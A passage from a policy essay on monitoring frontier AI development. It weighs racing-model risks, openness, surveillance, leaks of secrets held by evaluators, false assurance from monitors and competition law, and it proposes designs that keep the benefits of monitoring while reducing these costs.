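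The racing model can illustrate the disagreement between Goertzel and Bostrom. With two teams, enmity of 1, µ of 2 and private information, the risk is 33%. If openness makes all capabilities public and halves enmity, but also brings the teams closer by reducing µ to 1, the risk rises to 42%. If µ falls only to 1.5, the risk drops to 30%. Goertzel's position is therefore stronger if openness builds a lot of goodwill, and Bostrom's is stronger if it mostly helps competitors catch up.

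Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, found that people within the AI safety community also disagreed about how open AI development should be. Bostrom favors openness about safety methods and, in general, about goals and governance. He is unsure about sharing capabilities and worries most about sharing science and code, especially near the end of a race. Monitoring can collect most of the information he wants to be open without requiring anyone to publish code.

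### Surveillance and state power

Bostrom also made the best-known argument for extreme surveillance, in his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He asks what would happen if someone discovered an easy way for almost anyone to cause mass destruction. A few people would probably use it, so civilization might survive only by watching everyone. He imagines people wearing devices with always-on cameras and microphones. He doesn't recommend building such a system now, and he acknowledges that a tyrant could use it to stay in power.

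Monitoring AGI development doesn't yet require intrusive surveillance. A few companies with enormous data centers do most of the development, and officials can inspect them without watching anyone at home. But as training becomes more efficient, dangerous projects will need fewer chips, and finding them could require much more intrusive methods. That is a reason to set legal limits on surveillance now, while inspecting a few companies is still enough.

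Even modest monitoring can shift power toward the government that does it. Bostrom points out that better knowledge of AI capabilities would help a government see when and where to take over a leading project. In 2026, the US government reviewed models under secret rules and suspended Anthropic's for 19 days. De Mooy reports that roughly 100 approved organizations, chosen by unpublished criteria, had access under the review process. Officials who decide who gets the most capable AI could use that power to reward their friends.

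Information collected through monitoring can also be used for purposes other than safety. *Incumbent Advantage*, from AI Central, a newsletter critical of the leading developers, reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) plans to demand information and executive testimony from METR as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. The FTC may have good reason to investigate, but developers who expect such demands may show evaluators less. Governments can reduce this problem by stating in advance how they may use the information and by letting companies appeal.

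### Leaks of secrets

An overseer that collects secrets from every leading developer is an attractive target for spies. Embedded evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). There doesn't seem to be a public case of an AI evaluator leaking a developer's secrets, but other overseers have had secrets stolen. In 2016, hackers broke into the US Securities and Exchange Commission's filing system and took companies' unpublished financial results, which traders used to make more than $4 million.

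The damage depends on what leaks. If thieves obtain only capability figures, private information becomes public. In the main two-team example, a 20% chance of such a leak raises the risk from 33% to 35%, so monitoring is still worthwhile if it reduces the risk by more than two percentage points in other ways. A stolen research method would be worse because it would also help rivals catch up. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that spying brought forward the Soviet atomic bomb by one or two years.

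Evaluators can protect most of these secrets by working on the developer's own computers. They rarely need a copy of a model's weights, and they can often check a calculation without taking the data away. Developers already have thousands of employees who know some of their secrets, so a few carefully chosen evaluators may add little risk, though a central government database would add much more.

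### False assurance

People may relax after a good report, even if the monitor missed something important. The earlier example of 1,000 projects, 100 of them unsafe, shows how this could do harm. Suppose other safeguards prevent half of the disasters, leaving 50. A monitor then catches 70 of the unsafe projects, and officials stop them. Even if everyone drops the other safeguards for projects that pass, only the 30 it missed cause disasters. But if the monitor catches only 40, there are 60 disasters, 10 more than there would be without a monitor.

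GCRI's 2020 survey, which missed the significance of GPT-3, could have given this kind of false assurance. Compute thresholds could also give it. De Mooy notes that training that takes little compute after the main run can change a model's abilities without pushing it over a threshold. She also points out that the US review would let a company announce that its model had passed, although the public cannot see the criteria. Customers might take a pass as proof of safety when officials had tested only for cyberattacks.

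Monitors should therefore report what they could not examine along with what they found. Governments should also keep other safeguards in place for models that pass the tests, at least until they know how often the tests miss a danger.

### Competition law

Competitors who exchange information about AGI may break the law even if they want to make AGI safer. The main US competition statute, the Sherman Act, restricts agreements among rivals to limit output. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a joint decision to slow AI development could look like such an agreement, and that existing legal exemptions offer only partial protection. Miller (2026) reports in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Amodei asked in September for a waiver that would let developers discuss joint limits on their pace.

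Officials were skeptical of an antitrust exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson as saying that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, a former head of antitrust enforcement at the Justice Department, said genuine cooperation on safety doesn't need an exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Altman also said that OpenAI didn't have to wait for one. But AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* reports that the government withdrew its guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026.

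An agreement about safety can be illegal. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* describes a European case in which carmakers worked together on cleaner exhaust systems, then agreed not to do better than the law required, and were fined about $1 billion. AI developers could make the same mistake by agreeing on a common safety standard and promising not to exceed it. Clubic also quotes John Bergmayer, a lawyer at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, who thinks the companies made trouble for themselves by talking about slowing down, when they could have stressed joint work on safety procedures and treated any delay as a consequence.

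In 2014, US agencies announced that companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks, such as signs of an intrusion and ways to block it. The policy did not cover prices, output or business plans. According to Mondaq, it could be a model for sharing information about AI threats and vulnerabilities, but it doesn't settle whether companies may coordinate on capabilities, release dates or the pace of development.

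Competition law and the racing model therefore raise concerns about much the same information. Under both, rivals can more safely share facts about dangers and defenses than about how capable their next models will be. This is awkward for people who want companies to organize a slowdown themselves. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, would prefer companies to design the necessary tools voluntarily before the government steps in, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. But companies would need more help from the government as those tools came closer to setting a common pace.

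### How to lower these costs

Several design choices would keep most of the value of monitoring while reducing the harm:

- **Send different facts to different people.** Developers would publish safety methods and incidents promptly. Detailed capability figures would go to a regulator or evaluator.
- **Delay or simplify public figures.** If leading developers are about three months apart, a figure published six months late tells a rival little about the current race. Officials would still receive it immediately.
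- **Keep secrets where they are.** Evaluators would work on the developer's computers and take away only their conclusions.
- **Limit the government's discretion.** De Mooy proposes that a review should end in release by default unless officials cite a legal power to continue the restriction. She also wants annual public statistics on how many models they reviewed, how long this took and what they decided.
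- **Combine several tests.** Compute thresholds can help officials decide where to look, but they also need to test for dangerous abilities and check for changes after training.
- **Use an intermediary.** Companies would report to a government agency or independent auditor instead of to each other. They could also ask the Justice Department to review a planned exchange in advance.

If officials keep capability figures secret, outsiders can't check whether the officials understood or acted on them. METR's published estimate for Anthropic was too vague to show whether the company had crossed its threshold. It would be more useful to say publicly whether a company has crossed its threshold, keep the evidence confidential, and have a second evaluator check the judgment.

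An agreement to slow down would be harder to arrange this way, because each company needs to know that the others are complying. An auditor could confirm that every company was below an agreed limit without revealing how far below. If one company crossed it, the auditor would have to tell the others, and they would learn that a rival had pulled ahead just when that news was most likely to restart the race.
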